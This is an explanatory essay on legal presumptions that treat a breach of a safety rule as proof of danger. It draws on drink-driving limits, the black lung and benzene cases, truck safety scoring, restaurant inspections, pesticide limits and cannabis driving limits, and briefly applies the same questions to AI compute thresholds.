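# Presumptions of danger from regulatory non-compliance

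## What a broken rule can be made to prove

A presumption of danger from regulatory non-compliance is a legal rule under which breaking a safety requirement counts as proof that people were at risk. Legislators write such presumptions into statutes on workplaces, products and driving, courts have created others in damages claims, and drafters of rules for artificial intelligence now also use them. These presumptions exist because danger is often hard to prove, especially when nothing has gone wrong yet, while a breach is usually easy to prove.

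Suppose an inspector finds a power press running without the guard that the regulations require. No one has been hurt. The owner admits that the guard is missing but insists that the press is harmless, because the operator works it from a panel two metres away. The breach is not in dispute, but whether it proves anything more, such as danger, depends on the legal effect that a legislature, regulator or court has given it.

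A breach is a failure to meet a legal requirement, whether or not it endangered anyone. A hazard is something that can injure, here the closing jaws of the press. Risk is how likely an injury is and how severe it would be. It is high if the operator feeds the metal in by hand and close to nil if the press is behind a locked door. Harm is the injury itself. A breach may create almost no risk, as with an unguarded press behind a locked door, and a press that complies with the rule may still be dangerous if its approved guard has a gap wide enough for a small hand.

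The guard rule forbids something, as a speed limit does. Other thresholds are triggers, which are lawful to cross but bring extra duties. A statute might let a plant store any amount of ammonia, but require an emergency plan once the stock passes a set tonnage. The owner breaches nothing until he neglects the plan. The tonnage still rests on an inference from a number to a danger, but that inference is used to justify the duty, not to show that anyone has done wrong.

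### Six effects of a breach

Lawmakers can give a breach any of the effects in this table, listed from strongest to weakest. "Authority" means the regulator or prosecutor or, in a damages claim, the injured claimant.

| Effect of the breach | What the authority must prove | What the violator can do about danger | Who loses if the evidence on danger is evenly balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per se rule: the breach is itself the violation | The breach | Nothing; danger is irrelevant | The question does not arise |
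| Conclusive presumption of danger | The breach | Nothing; no evidence can displace the presumption | The violator, who would lose even with the better evidence |
| Rebuttable presumption, with the burden of persuasion on the violator | The breach | Convince the decision-maker that there was no danger | The violator |
| Rebuttable presumption, with only the burden of production on the violator | The breach, and also the danger once the violator brings evidence against it | Bring some evidence that there was no danger | The authority, once that evidence is in |
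| Some evidence of danger | The breach and the danger; the breach counts towards the danger | Contest the danger | The authority |
| No bearing on danger | The breach, and the danger from other facts | Contest the danger | The authority |

The party with the burden of persuasion must convince the decision-maker of a fact or lose, so it loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. The U.S. Department of Labor used to apply a "true doubt" rule to claims for black lung benefits, under which the miner won in that situation. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this rule in *Director, OWCP v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies decide cases, places the "burden of proof" on whoever asks for an order, unless another statute provides otherwise. The Court read the phrase to mean the burden of persuasion, so a claimant must lose if the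 evidence is evenly balanced. A legislature that wants the other side to lose ties therefore has to write that into the statute.

The burden of production is lighter than the burden of persuasion. U.S. Department of Labor guidance for judges in benefits cases calls it the burden of "going forward" with evidence and distinguishes it from the "risk of non-persuasion". Under California's Evidence Code, which a state appeal court quoted in *Coffey v. Shiomoto* (2013), the court must assume the presumed fact until the other side introduces evidence that would support a finding against it. The court then decides on the evidence, without regard to the presumption.

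The difference could decide the press owner's case. If he has only the burden of production, he can call the operator to testify to working from two metres away, and the inspector must then prove that hands do come near the jaws. If the owner has the burden of persuasion, the same testimony must convince the court that they do not, and he loses if the court only half believes it. US workplace and mine safety law uses presumptions of several of these strengths.

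In both of the top two rows, the authority wins by proving that the guard was missing, but the decisions establish different things. Under a per se rule, the owner is liable for running an unguarded press, without any finding that the press was dangerous. Under a conclusive presumption, the court must treat the press as dangerous. Drafters often achieve this with a deeming provision, which treats one fact as true once the authority proves another. The difference matters when another part of the statute depends on danger, such as a higher penalty or a power to close the workshop. The authority can use a conclusive presumption to establish that element, but must still prove it after a per se violation.

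The rows also differ in when someone decides whether a press is dangerous. With a per se rule or a conclusive presumption, the legislature or regulator decides once for every press in the country, including the one behind the locked door. Under the rules near the bottom of the table, a court decides separately for each press. Deciding once saves the cost of hearings and tells owners in advance what they must do, but it penalises some harmless breaches. Deciding each time avoids penalising those breaches, but it lets dangerous presses run whenever the inspector lacks the evidence to prove the danger. A rebuttable presumption is a general judgement that the violator may challenge at his own expense.

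Most schemes mix these forms. Drink-driving law in the United States has used most of them, and its history shows why a legislature might move from one to another.

### Blood alcohol: from presumption to offence

The first American drink-driving laws left danger to be decided at trial. They set no threshold, and prosecutors had to prove each driver's condition. New York passed what is generally regarded as the country's first such law in 1910, according to the Indiana Legal Archive's *Drunkenness*, and California followed in 1913 with a ban on driving by any "intoxicated person".

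In 1938 Rolla Harger, a biochemist at Indiana University, introduced the "Drunkometer", which estimated a person's alcohol level from breath blown into a balloon. That year he also helped the National Safety Council draft a model act that attached legal effects to blood-alcohol levels. (A level of 0.10 percent means 0.10 grams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood.) Under the act, the court presumed that a driver at 0.05 percent or less was not under the influence, and that a driver at 0.15 percent or more was. Between those levels, the court weighed the reading with the other evidence. Indiana became the first state to adopt the model, in 1939.

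*The History of 0.08 Percent Alcohol Concentration in Minnesota* (van Dyck, 2003) describes the state's later steps, which are a compact version of what happened nationally. Minnesota adopted a presumptive level of 0.15 in 1955 and lowered it to 0.10 in 1967, as evidence mounted that crash risk rises with blood alcohol. In 1971 it kept the 0.10 level but changed its legal effect by making it a crime to drive at that level, regardless of any other evidence of impairment.

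The presumption left more open to dispute than prosecutors liked. Mapp's *Consideration of a Per Se Law for Driving Under the Influence* (1980), a report for Virginia's highway research council, describes how it worked. If a driver had a blood alcohol reading of 0.10 or above, the judge or jury had to accept that he was under the influence unless he brought enough evidence to the contrary, for instance that he could hold his liquor or that his driving was unimpaired. Since some jurors might believe him, prosecutors invariably called the arresting officer to describe the driver's condition. Some courts required this testimony even when the driver was willing to plead guilty. Much of the public saw drink-driving as an error of judgement, and juries sometimes acquitted drivers with readings above 0.10, especially socially prominent ones. Enforcement was also slack, with average readings among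 arrested drivers of 0.17 in Virginia and 0.20 nationwide.

Prosecutors in California had similar trouble. The state created a presumption of intoxication at 0.10 in 1969, and 47 states had such statutes by 1972. In *Burg v. Municipal Court* (1983), the Supreme Court of California observed that a driver had been able to escape conviction merely by raising a doubt about his intoxication, whatever his reading. This presumption was weaker than the one Mapp describes, which shifted the burden of proof to the driver.

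Norway in 1936 and Sweden in 1941 had already made driving above a set blood alcohol level an offence in itself, known as a per se offence. In 1970 the drafters of the Uniform Vehicle Code, a template for state traffic laws, added a per se provision. Thirteen states had per se laws when Mapp wrote, and 45 had them by 1991, according to the federal report *Alcohol Limits for Drivers* (1991). Congress had helped by offering grants from 1982 to states that met several conditions, one of them a per se limit of 0.10. Massachusetts was the last state to adopt a per se law. In 2001 a reading of 0.08 there was still only evidence of impairment, according to *Legislative History of .08 Per Se Laws* (Rodriguez-Iglesias, Wiliszowski and Lacey, 2001). By March 2004 every state had a per se law, according to *.08 BAC Illegal per se Level* (2004), a bulletin from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency.

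In 1981, the California legislature kept the offence of driving under the influence and added a separate one, driving with 0.10 percent or more of alcohol in the blood. Richard Burg, whose blood contained 0.23 percent 50 minutes after his arrest, challenged the new offence. His supporters argued that it amounted to a conclusive presumption of intoxication. The court unanimously disagreed, quoting its counterpart in Washington State: "The statute does not presume, it defines." Intoxication was not part of the new offence, so there was nothing to presume. The prosecution still had to prove, beyond reasonable doubt, that the driver's level had reached 0.10 while he was driving.

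Danger still mattered, but the legislature had settled that question, and the court reviewed its judgement lightly, asking only whether the figure bore a rational relation to public safety. The evidence was strong. Mapp cited an American Medical Association summary of 57 studies, which found that some drivers showed impairment at 0.04 percent and that crash involvement rose rapidly from 0.08. The court cited experts who held that every driver is impaired at 0.10. Cannabis limits have no comparably firm science behind them. Under the older law, this kind of evidence could come up in a single driver's trial, as in *People v. Lachman* (1972), where a chemist testified about what a reading between 0.10 and 0.15 meant.

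At trial, the driver could still contest only the measurement. He could attack the accuracy of the test or the way the police carried it out, or argue that his level had been lower at the wheel than at the police station. Donnellan (1982), in *Driving With 0.10% Blood Alcohol*, thought this last point unprovable and proposed defining the offence by the level at the time of the test. The California Vehicle Code now contains a rebuttable presumption that a driver who tests at 0.08 or more within a set period was at that level while driving. California's per se rule about danger thus relies on a rebuttable presumption about measurement. The prosecution must still prove impairment for the separate offence of driving under the influence, which the state's supreme court called the "generic" offence in *People v. McNeal* (2009).

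Per se laws did make convictions easier, though the early figures are uncertain. Macdonald and Wagner (1981), in *Report on a National Study of Preliminary Breath Test (PBT) and Illegal per se Laws*, drew heavily on interviews with prosecutors, judges and police, and estimated that the laws had raised guilty pleas by an average of 12 percent and convictions by 9 percent. Yet prosecutors preferred to charge both the per se offence and impaired driving, partly because some juries would not convict on a number alone and wanted to hear that the driver had looked drunk, even though the legislature had made that irrelevant to the per se offence.

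Making convictions easier does not necessarily make roads safer. Mapp, who favoured a per se law, conceded that no country had shown a lasting deterrent effect. Britain's 1967 law brought a sharp fall in casualties, but the effect faded once drivers noticed that the police were enforcing it no more often than the old one.

Opponents of per se laws pointed to the heavy drinker who drives tolerably well at a blood alcohol level that would disable most people. He can contest a rebuttable presumption by showing that he was fit to drive, but a per se rule doesn't allow that defence. Mapp answered that tolerance is limited and mostly disappears above 0.10, so few such drivers exist at that level. He was less sure about lower levels. The bill he recommended to Virginia's legislature therefore made 0.10 an offence in itself, while a reading between 0.08 and 0.10 would raise a presumption that an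 unusually tolerant driver could rebut. Drafters can use the same arrangement wherever a measurement is closely linked to danger at the top of a range and less closely lower down.

Once driving above a set blood alcohol limit was itself the offence, the argument about danger moved to the legislatures, which had to decide where to set the limit. Utah and Oregon had 0.08 limits in force by 1983. In 2000 Congress told the remaining states to adopt 0.08 by fiscal year 2004 or lose 2 percent of their federal highway construction money, rising to 8 percent, and every state had the limit by 2005. Utah lowered its limit to 0.05 on 30 December 2018 and was still the only state to have done so in October 2026, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in *Utah's stricter alcohol limit linked to lasting drop in alcohol-related crashes* (2026). The institute linked the change to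 a fall of nearly 9 percent in alcohol-related crashes over four years.

Washington's Senate voted 26 to 23 for the same limit in January 2026. KNKX's *Lower drunk driving limit approved by WA Senate* (2026) reported that 936 people died in the state between 2020 and 2024 in crashes involving a drinking driver, 156 of them in crashes where the impaired driver was below 0.08. Senators were weighing the danger posed by a whole class of drivers, and under a per se limit no individual driver in that class could contest that danger in court.

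Rules for AI raise the same choice. A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Like blood alcohol, it is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for something hard to measure. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability, for example in helping someone to make a biological weapon. A legislature can make either one conclusive, let the developer rebut it, as the EU's AI Act does with its compute figure, or require a regulator to prove the danger of each model. Compute thresholds normally trigger extra safety duties, so the dispute will usually be about which developers owe those duties, before anyone has broken a rule.

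## Checking that a requirement tracks danger

Anyone who wants to presume danger from a breach first has to show that breaches and danger tend to occur together. American courts check this when a business challenges a presumption, and they accept weaker evidence from Congress than from an agency.

### What the courts ask for

In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.* (1976), 22 coal mine operators challenged the presumptions in Congress's black lung benefits law before the Supreme Court. Black lung is an irreversible disease caused by breathing coal dust. If a miner with ten years in the mines had black lung, the law presumed that the mines had caused it. If a miner with 15 years underground had a totally disabling lung impairment, the law presumed that black lung had disabled him. Operators could rebut both presumptions. Neither presumption required an operator to have broken a rule, but the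 Court applies the same test to presumptions in other civil statutes on economic matters.

The Court asked only for "some rational connection between the fact proved and the ultimate fact presumed". Congress had heard medical testimony that the disease was noticeably common among miners with ten years' work, and the Surgeon General had testified that its prevalence began to climb steadily at about 15 years underground. The operators objected that years of work are a crude measure, because some mines are much dustier than others. The Court accepted that dust levels matter, but a miner can rarely prove how dusty a tunnel was decades ago, so Congress could rely on years of work, which he can prove.

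Congress had also barred officials from rejecting a claim solely because a chest X-ray showed no disease. Congress had evidence from a study of some 200 miners with clear X-rays, in which autopsies found black lung in about a quarter. Other doctors thought good X-rays were reliable. The Court left that dispute to Congress, which had to decide whether miners or operators should bear the risk of an unreliable test.

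One presumption in the statute was conclusive. It treated a miner with the advanced form of the disease as totally disabled, although Congress had heard that some such miners had little or no disability. The Court upheld this presumption too. Congress could have awarded benefits for the advanced disease itself, without mentioning disability, so the operators were really objecting to its choice of words. For economic legislation of this kind, Congress can use a conclusive presumption wherever it could have written the equivalent per se rule.

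Agencies have less freedom, because they must stay within the powers their statutes give them. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, ran into this constraint when it regulated benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 it cut the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1. It had very little evidence of harm at 10 ppm and relied instead on a general policy for carcinogens, under which it presumed that no level was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and then set the limit as low as industry could manage.

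In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the benzene decision, the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new limit on benzene exposure. The statute lets OSHA issue standards that are "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces. Justice Stevens, who wrote the main opinion, reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of all risk, since driving a car and breathing city air carry some risk but few people consider them unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find that workers faced a significant risk under the old limit before tightening it.

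The evidence fell well short of that. Only one study, by Dow Chemical, pointed to leukaemia at such low exposures. It found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 would have been expected, and none of the three seemed to have been exposed to more than 9 ppm. But the study did not treat this as proof, because the men had probably handled other carcinogens and workers with much higher benzene exposure had no leukaemia deaths. An industry witness calculated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected the figure without offering one of its own.

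Stevens did not set a numerical threshold for a significant risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly fall short, while a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly breathing petrol vapour would be fatal. OSHA did not need scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions, as long as reputable scientists supported them. He also suggested that OSHA could set a limit at 5 ppm and still require monitoring and medical tests below that level to check whether the limit was too lax. Combining a trigger with a limit in this way is useful when evidence is thin, because the trigger's extra duties produce the data needed to justify or revise the limit.

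The ruling's reach is sometimes overstated. Four of the nine justices dissented, and only three signed the passage that required OSHA to prove that a significant risk was more likely than not. Justice Powell, whose vote was needed for a majority, left open whether OSHA could rest such a finding partly on a properly adopted general policy. Congress can also reverse the burden of proof, as it had already done for some toxic substances. The test still had practical effects. In 1985 the Labor Secretary declined to tighten dust limits in cottonseed mills for lack of evidence of significant risk, according to a Justice Department brief, even though the medical experts agreed that the dust was biologically active and recommended health checks for the workers.

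### A presumption without evidence

The D.C. Circuit's *National Mining Association v. Babbitt* (1999), unlike the benzene decision, which concerned the evidence for a limit, is the clearest example of a federal appeals court striking down a presumption because the facts did not support it.

Underground coal mining can cause subsidence, the sinking of the land above. In 1992 Congress required mine operators to repair or pay for the resulting damage to homes. To make claims easier, the Interior Department's mining office presumed that a mine had caused any damage from earth movement within a zone around it. Inspectors would find the zone by drawing a line from the edge of the workings up to the surface, tilted outwards from vertical by an "angle of draw" of 30 degrees. The zone would reach 58 metres beyond the edge of a mine 100 metres deep, and 231 metres beyond the edge of one 400 metres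 deep.

The operator had only the burden of production, but the court held that even this burden needs a factual basis. The proven fact must make the presumed fact more likely than not, and a presumption is irrational if another explanation is also reasonably likely.

The government had no evidence that damage to houses was likely within the zone. Its evidence was about where the ground might sink, and the angle marks the farthest point where it might. Near that edge the ground sinks so little that buildings usually survive. Syd Peng's textbook on mine ground control, which the government had cited, called the angle "practically meaningless" for structural damage. The government also had no evidence for using one angle throughout the country, and Peng put the range at 15 to 45 degrees. The zone was wider for deeper mines, even though they pose less risk to buildings. The agency had considered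 a narrower zone based on where the ground stretches most, with an angle about 10 degrees smaller on average. Its lawyers conceded that damage was more likely there, but the agency kept the wider zone because it marked where subsidence *might* occur.

The court thought a mere possibility could not justify presuming that a mine had caused damage. It was not persuaded by the argument that the presumption made liability easier to establish, since by that logic the government could dispense with proof altogether. It also found the presumption's trigger, "earth movement", unintelligible. The government's lawyer told the judges that this meant movement without some other cause, such as an earthquake or flood, but the cause was what the presumption was supposed to settle.

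The regulation let states and companies apply for a different angle, but the government did not claim that this could justify an otherwise unreasonable presumption. *Babbitt* suggests that drafters need a sound general rule even when they provide an exemption procedure.

The agency suspended the presumption in December 1999, but the words were still in the rulebook more than 25 years later. It removed them in 2016 as part of a larger rule, but Congress cancelled that rule, which restored the words. OSMRE (2025), as the mining office is now known, announced that it would delete them again, effective in January 2026 unless it received serious objections. Under the text it proposed to keep, regulators must consider all relevant and reasonably available information about the cause, so proof is case by case.

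### How many violators are dangerous?

The test in *Babbitt* is whether danger is more likely than not, given the breach. Safety studies usually measure something else, such as how much more often dangerous operators break the rule than safe ones do. To work out the probability of danger given a breach from such a study, a drafter needs the base rate, which is the share of all regulated operators who are dangerous.

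Suppose that 100 of 1,000 power presses are dangerous because a worker's hand can reach the jaws. Inspectors find the guard missing on 80 percent of the dangerous presses and 10 percent of the safe ones. The association is strong, since dangerous presses are eight times as likely to lack a guard. But there are nine times as many safe presses, so the inspectors will find 80 dangerous presses without guards and 90 safe ones. Only 47 percent of the presses in breach are dangerous, and an agency that had to meet the *Babbitt* test would narrowly fail.

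The table shows how this share, called the predictive value, changes with the base rate and with the strength of the association.

| Share of all presses that are dangerous | Dangerous share of presses in breach, if 80% of dangerous and 10% of safe presses lack a guard | Dangerous share of presses in breach, if 80% of dangerous and 40% of safe presses lack a guard |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14% | 4% |
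| 10% | 47% | 18% |
| 30% | 77% | 46% |

The general rule is easiest to write in odds. The odds that a violator is dangerous equal the odds that anyone in the group is dangerous, multiplied by the ratio of the two breach rates:

odds of danger after a breach = odds of danger before × (breach rate among the dangerous ÷ breach rate among the safe)

With a ratio of 8, a violation makes danger more likely than not if more than one press in nine is dangerous. With a ratio of 2, more than one in three must be. The same guard rule might therefore support a presumption of danger in old metal shops, where dangerous presses may be more common, but not in new ones. The same arithmetic applies to a compute threshold, once we know how closely compute tracks capability.

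An estimate of predictive value also depends on where the base rate comes from. Inspectors often visit workplaces after a complaint or an accident, so danger is more common among the places they see than in the industry as a whole. If an agency measures predictive value from those visits and then applies its presumption to routine inspections, it will overstate the danger.

Compliance needs the same check. In the first example, 20 of the 830 presses with guards are still dangerous. A court that treated a guard as proof of safety would be wrong for only about 2 percent of guarded presses, but it would miss a fifth of all the dangerous presses.

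The guard rule may still be a good one despite its low predictive value. Guards are cheap, and a per se rule requiring one on every press may prevent many injuries even if most unguarded presses would never have hurt anybody. The trouble comes when the law attaches serious consequences to a finding of danger that is probably false. How well a breach predicts danger also depends on what counts as dangerous. If a one-in-a-thousand chance of death is enough, as Stevens thought it might be, then nearly all dangerous workplaces will go a year without a death, and counting deaths will badly understate the danger. Truck safety data, the largest test of whether breaches predict harm, have this problem.

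### Trucks: too few violations to learn from

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates American trucking and bus companies, scores them on past crashes and on violations that inspectors find at the roadside. It uses the scores to choose which companies receive a warning letter or an investigation. A high score does not create a legal presumption of danger, but the agency likewise infers risk from violations.

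In *Federal Motor Carrier Safety* (2014), the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, tested whether motor carriers' violations of safety regulations predict crashes. It scored 314,757 carriers using the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's method and data from December 2007 to December 2009, then counted their crashes over the next 18 months. It also examined about 750 individual regulations. For 593 of them, fewer than 1 percent of carriers had a violation, too few to show whether violations predicted crashes. Of the rest, 13 showed some link to crashes in at least half of the tests, and only two showed a substantial and reliable link in all of them.

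The other rules may still prevent many crashes, but this cannot be seen in the data when almost everyone obeys them. Rare violations are a warning sign for the drafter of a presumption, because no one can check the inference from breach to danger against experience. The inference would have to rest on engineering or medical evidence about how the breach causes harm.

Grouping violations into categories gave clearer results, though some were awkward. For each category, the table compares carriers whose scores reached FMCSA's intervention threshold with the other carriers it scored.

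| Category | Crashes per 100 vehicles, carriers above the threshold | Crashes per 100 vehicles, carriers below it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe driving | 7.13 | 3.55 |
| Hours of service | 6.63 | 3.62 |
| Vehicle maintenance | 5.56 | 3.64 |
| Hazardous materials | 5.47 | 3.46 |
| Driver fitness | 2.87 | 3.94 |
| Drugs and alcohol | 3.24 | 5.21 |

Speeding and similar driving offences were associated with about twice the normal crash rate. Driver fitness violations, which cover matters such as licences and medical certificates, were associated with a lower rate than normal, so a presumption of danger based on them would have applied to the wrong carriers. The drugs and alcohol figures are based on only 571 carriers above the threshold, and the relationship with crash rates reversed when GAO required more data for each carrier.

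FMCSA gave its strongest label, "high risk", to 7,201 carriers with poor scores in several categories. As a group they were more dangerous, with 8.38 crashes per 100 vehicles against 3.55 for the other scored carriers. But only 39.0 percent of them had a crash during the 18 months, compared with 31.6 percent of the others. GAO concluded that FMCSA might have used its time on more than 4,000 carriers that did not crash.

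That criticism is partly unfair, because a carrier without a crash may still be dangerous. Forty percent of the carriers had a single vehicle, and these had about five crashes per 100 vehicles over the period. A one-vehicle carrier twice as dangerous as its peers would still have roughly a 90 percent chance of no crash. A better argument against the scores is that they are unstable. One extra violation could raise the violation rate of a carrier with five inspections 20 times as much as that of a carrier with 100. Nearly all the one-vehicle carriers that received an unsafe-driving score were above the threshold.

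GAO then tried scoring only carriers with at least 20 inspections or 20 vehicles, depending on the category. This method labelled 6,007 carriers high risk, and 67.1 percent of them crashed. The group's crash rate per vehicle was almost unchanged, at 8.25. Part of the improvement came from a higher base rate, because the stricter method left out most small firms. Of the carriers it scored, 48 percent went on to crash, against 32 percent under FMCSA's method. The stricter method scored only 14 percent of carriers instead of 28 percent, so FMCSA would have to find dangerous small firms in other ways.

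The Department of Transportation disputed parts of GAO's analysis. An FMCSA-funded study released the same week found that the system identified risky carriers better than the one it had replaced, as Safety+Health's *CSA* reported. Both findings can be true, since the FMCSA-funded study compared the scores with an older method, while GAO compared them with what happened to individual firms.

A panel of statisticians and transport researchers convened by the National Academies later found that the approach was sensible but that the statistics needed work, and that data on crashes and miles driven were often missing or poor (*New Report Finds FMCSA's Safety Measurement System to Be Conceptually Sound*, 2017). In the full report, *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017), the panel criticised the severity weights, the points that make one violation count more than another, which FMCSA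 set largely by expert judgement and seldom changed. The panel preferred a model that estimates each weight from the data and updates it as more data arrive. FMCSA's *The National Academy of Sciences Correlation Study* set out a plan to run such a model at full scale in April 2019.

In the end, FMCSA kept its own method but simplified it. Its *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024) merged 959 violations into 116 groups and replaced a ten-point severity scale with two weights. It moved drug and alcohol violations into the unsafe driving category because they were too rare to identify high-crash carriers by themselves. Carriers flagged under the new method had 7.77 crashes per 100 vehicles, 10 percent more than those flagged under the old method. The national rate was 5.00. At the request of industry groups, the agency agreed to call the categories "compliance categories"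 instead of "safety categories", but it maintained that each was strongly related to safety. FleetOwner's *Trucking rulemakings to watch in 2026* listed the new scoring among the changes planned for that year.

Signs that someone is hiding something can predict danger better than a count of routine violations. For example, some carriers close after enforcement action and reopen under another name. FreightWaves' *FMCSA Delivers on 30-Year Promise With Motus Registration System* cites a 2012 GAO finding that 18 percent of new applicants with signs of having done this were later in a fatal or serious-injury crash, compared with 6 percent of other applicants. That difference would justify close scrutiny but not a presumption that any one such carrier will cause a serious crash, because 82 percent were not in one.

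GAO pointed out that how accurate the scores need to be depends on how they are used. If the agency sends a warning letter to a safe firm, it wastes a little postage and some of the firm's time, but an order to stop operating could close the firm. FMCSA had been planning to use the same data to decide which carriers were fit to operate, and GAO warned that the data's weaknesses would affect those decisions too.

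### When the result depends on the inspector

A presumption also depends on accurate records of breaches. Officers in some states cite certain truck violations more often than officers elsewhere, so two equally careful carriers can have different records because of where they drive. Individual entries may also be wrong. Carriers and drivers filed more than 71,000 correction requests in 2024, about 63,500 of them over inspections and violations, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA balancing the scales for fleets challenging bad Safer data* (2026). The officer who wrote up a violation could sometimes decide the challenge to it. FMCSA (2026) now requires states that receive its grants to offer up to three reviews, with new reviewers at the second and third. All states had adopted the process by October, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA's DataQs revisions now implemented nationwide* (2026). Appeals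 can correct a wrong entry, but they do little about differences in how strictly officers in each state cite violations.

Restaurant inspections show how large such differences can be. The first well-known study to compare inspectors' hygiene scores with outbreaks of food poisoning was encouraging. *Results of Routine Restaurant Inspections Can Predict Outbreaks of Foodborne Illness* (Irwin, Ballard, Grendon and colleagues, 1989) matched 28 Seattle-area restaurants that had had outbreaks with 56 that had not. The outbreak restaurants had averaged 83.8 out of 100 at their inspections, and the others 90.9. Restaurants with poor scores were five times as likely to have had an outbreak, and those that had kept risky foods at the wrong temperature were ten times as likely.

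Later studies elsewhere did not find the same pattern. *An Assessment of the Ability of Routine Restaurant Inspections to Predict Food-Borne Outbreaks in Miami-Dade County, Florida* (Cruz, Katz and Suarez, 2001) compared 51 restaurants that had outbreaks with 76 others chosen at random. The two groups had similar inspection results and similar numbers of critical violations. Only signs of vermin were more common in the outbreak group, with an odds ratio of 3.3 (confidence interval 1.1 to 13.1). *Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease* (Jones, Pavlin, LaFleur and colleagues, 2004) covered 167,574 inspections in Tennessee between 1993 and 2000. Average scores did not differ between restaurants with outbreaks and those without.

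The Tennessee data suggest that differences between inspectors are one reason. Individual inspectors' average scores ranged from 69 to 92, a gap of 23 points, while the gap between outbreak and other restaurants in Seattle had been only seven. If a score below 80 had created a presumption of danger, a restaurant's legal position could have depended on which inspector visited. None of the 12 violations that Tennessee inspectors cited most often was a critical food safety hazard, so the total scores largely reflected minor faults. Health departments also never hear of many outbreaks, which makes any real link between scores and outbreaks harder to detect.

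The Seattle study's stronger result for temperature control is more useful to a drafter than its result for overall scores. Bacteria multiply in food kept warm, so the breach has a known link to illness, and an inspector can check for it with a thermometer. Still, if one restaurant in 1,000 has a reported outbreak in a normal year, a tenfold increase raises the risk only to one in 100. The study could not measure this yearly risk, because a third of the restaurants selected for it had had outbreaks. Studies of this design measure the strength of an association, but calculating the predictive value also requires a base rate from another source.

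### Limits set for another purpose

Some limits, such as European limits on pesticide residues in food, are accurate and consistently measured but were never meant to mark the point where danger begins. Regulators set these limits from field trials that show how much residue remains when farmers use a pesticide properly. They then check that people eating the food would stay within safe intakes, and reject the limit if not. Where the safe intake is far higher than what people would consume from properly treated food, the legal limit may be a small fraction of a harmful amount. If no specific limit exists, a default of 0.01 milligrams per kilogram usually applies, which is roughly the lowest level that laboratories can reliably measure.

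Exceeding the limit is therefore good evidence that a farmer misused a pesticide, or that a shipment came from a country with different rules, but weak evidence that anyone will fall ill. *The 2022 European Union Report on Pesticide Residues in Food* (2024) covered 110,829 samples. Of these, 3.7 percent were over a limit, and 2.2 percent were treated as non-compliant because they were still over it after allowing for measurement uncertainty. The European Food Safety Authority, which published the report, nevertheless judged the risk to consumers from their estimated exposure to be low. To decide whether one shipment is dangerous, officials have to compare the likely intake with a health-based value for that pesticide, such as the amount a person can safely eat in a day.

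A regulator can still ban the sale of food over the limit, since the ban protects good farming practice and makes trade rules uniform. But deeming that food unsafe for every other legal purpose would be a mistake. A drafter who borrows an existing limit should therefore find out why its authors chose that number.

### Cannabis: a number without a curve

Washington State makes it an offence to drive with 5 nanograms or more of THC, the main intoxicating substance in cannabis, per millilitre of blood. Blood alcohol limits inspired cannabis limits for drivers, but THC behaves differently from alcohol. After someone smokes cannabis, the THC level in their blood peaks within minutes and then falls steeply, while the impairment can last for hours. A driver may be well below the limit by the time police draw blood. Daily users can have THC in their blood long after the effects have worn off.

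In *An Evaluation of Data from Drivers Arrested for Driving Under the Influence in Relation to Per se Limits for Cannabis*, written for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Logan, Kacinko and Beirness (2016) examined whether THC blood limits track impairment. They compared the police sobriety test results of 602 drivers arrested with only THC in their blood with those of 349 drug-free people. The tests distinguished the cannabis users from the drug-free group, but blood levels did not reliably distinguish drivers who did badly on the tests from those who did well. Every threshold the researchers tried would have misclassified many drivers in both directions, and they concluded that science could not support any numerical limit. However, police had already picked out the arrested drivers for driving badly, which narrows the range of behaviour in the sample and can hide a relationship between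 blood level and impairment.

Marcotte, Umlauf, Grelotti and colleagues (2022) avoided that problem in *Driving Performance and Cannabis Users' Perception of Safety*. They randomly assigned 191 regular cannabis users to smoke one of two strengths of cannabis or a placebo, then tested them in a driving simulator. Those who had smoked THC drove worse on average, but the level of THC in their blood did not predict how badly they drove. The stronger cannabis did not produce worse driving than the weaker, partly because experienced users adjust how much they inhale.

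Studies of real crashes have had trouble finding even an average effect of THC. *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk* (Compton and Berning, 2015) compared more than 3,000 drivers who had crashed in Virginia Beach with 6,000 who had not, on the same roads at similar times. Drivers with THC in their blood were 25 percent more likely to have crashed, but the excess disappeared after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and alcohol. Drivers at 0.08 percent blood alcohol were about four times as likely to crash as sober ones. The study counted anyone with detectable THC, including people who had smoked the day before, so it does not show that driving while high is safe, but it does suggest that a blood test for THC is a poor way to identify drivers who are high.

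Colorado chose the same 5-nanogram figure as Washington but gave it a weaker legal effect. A jury there may, but need not, infer from the reading that the driver was impaired. A daily user in Colorado can therefore argue that the reading reflects the previous night's smoking, which would be no defence to Washington's per se offence.

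## Proving danger in workplace and mine inspections

Under the benzene decision, OSHA must find a significant risk to workers before it tightens a standard. Its inspectors do not have to prove that risk again in each factory that breaks the standard. Danger can still matter, depending on the wording of the standard, the employer's defence and how severely the department grades the breach.

### The chicken saw

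In January 2014 an OSHA inspector visited a Sanderson Farms poultry plant in Laurel, Mississippi, where workers cut whole chickens in half by guiding them through a fixed saw. The blade was mounted on an arbor, a metal sleeve that joined it to the motor shaft. The arbor turned at 1,750 revolutions a minute and had no guard. The inspector cited the company because a federal standard requires a casing or trough around horizontal shafting seven feet (2.1 metres) or less above the floor.

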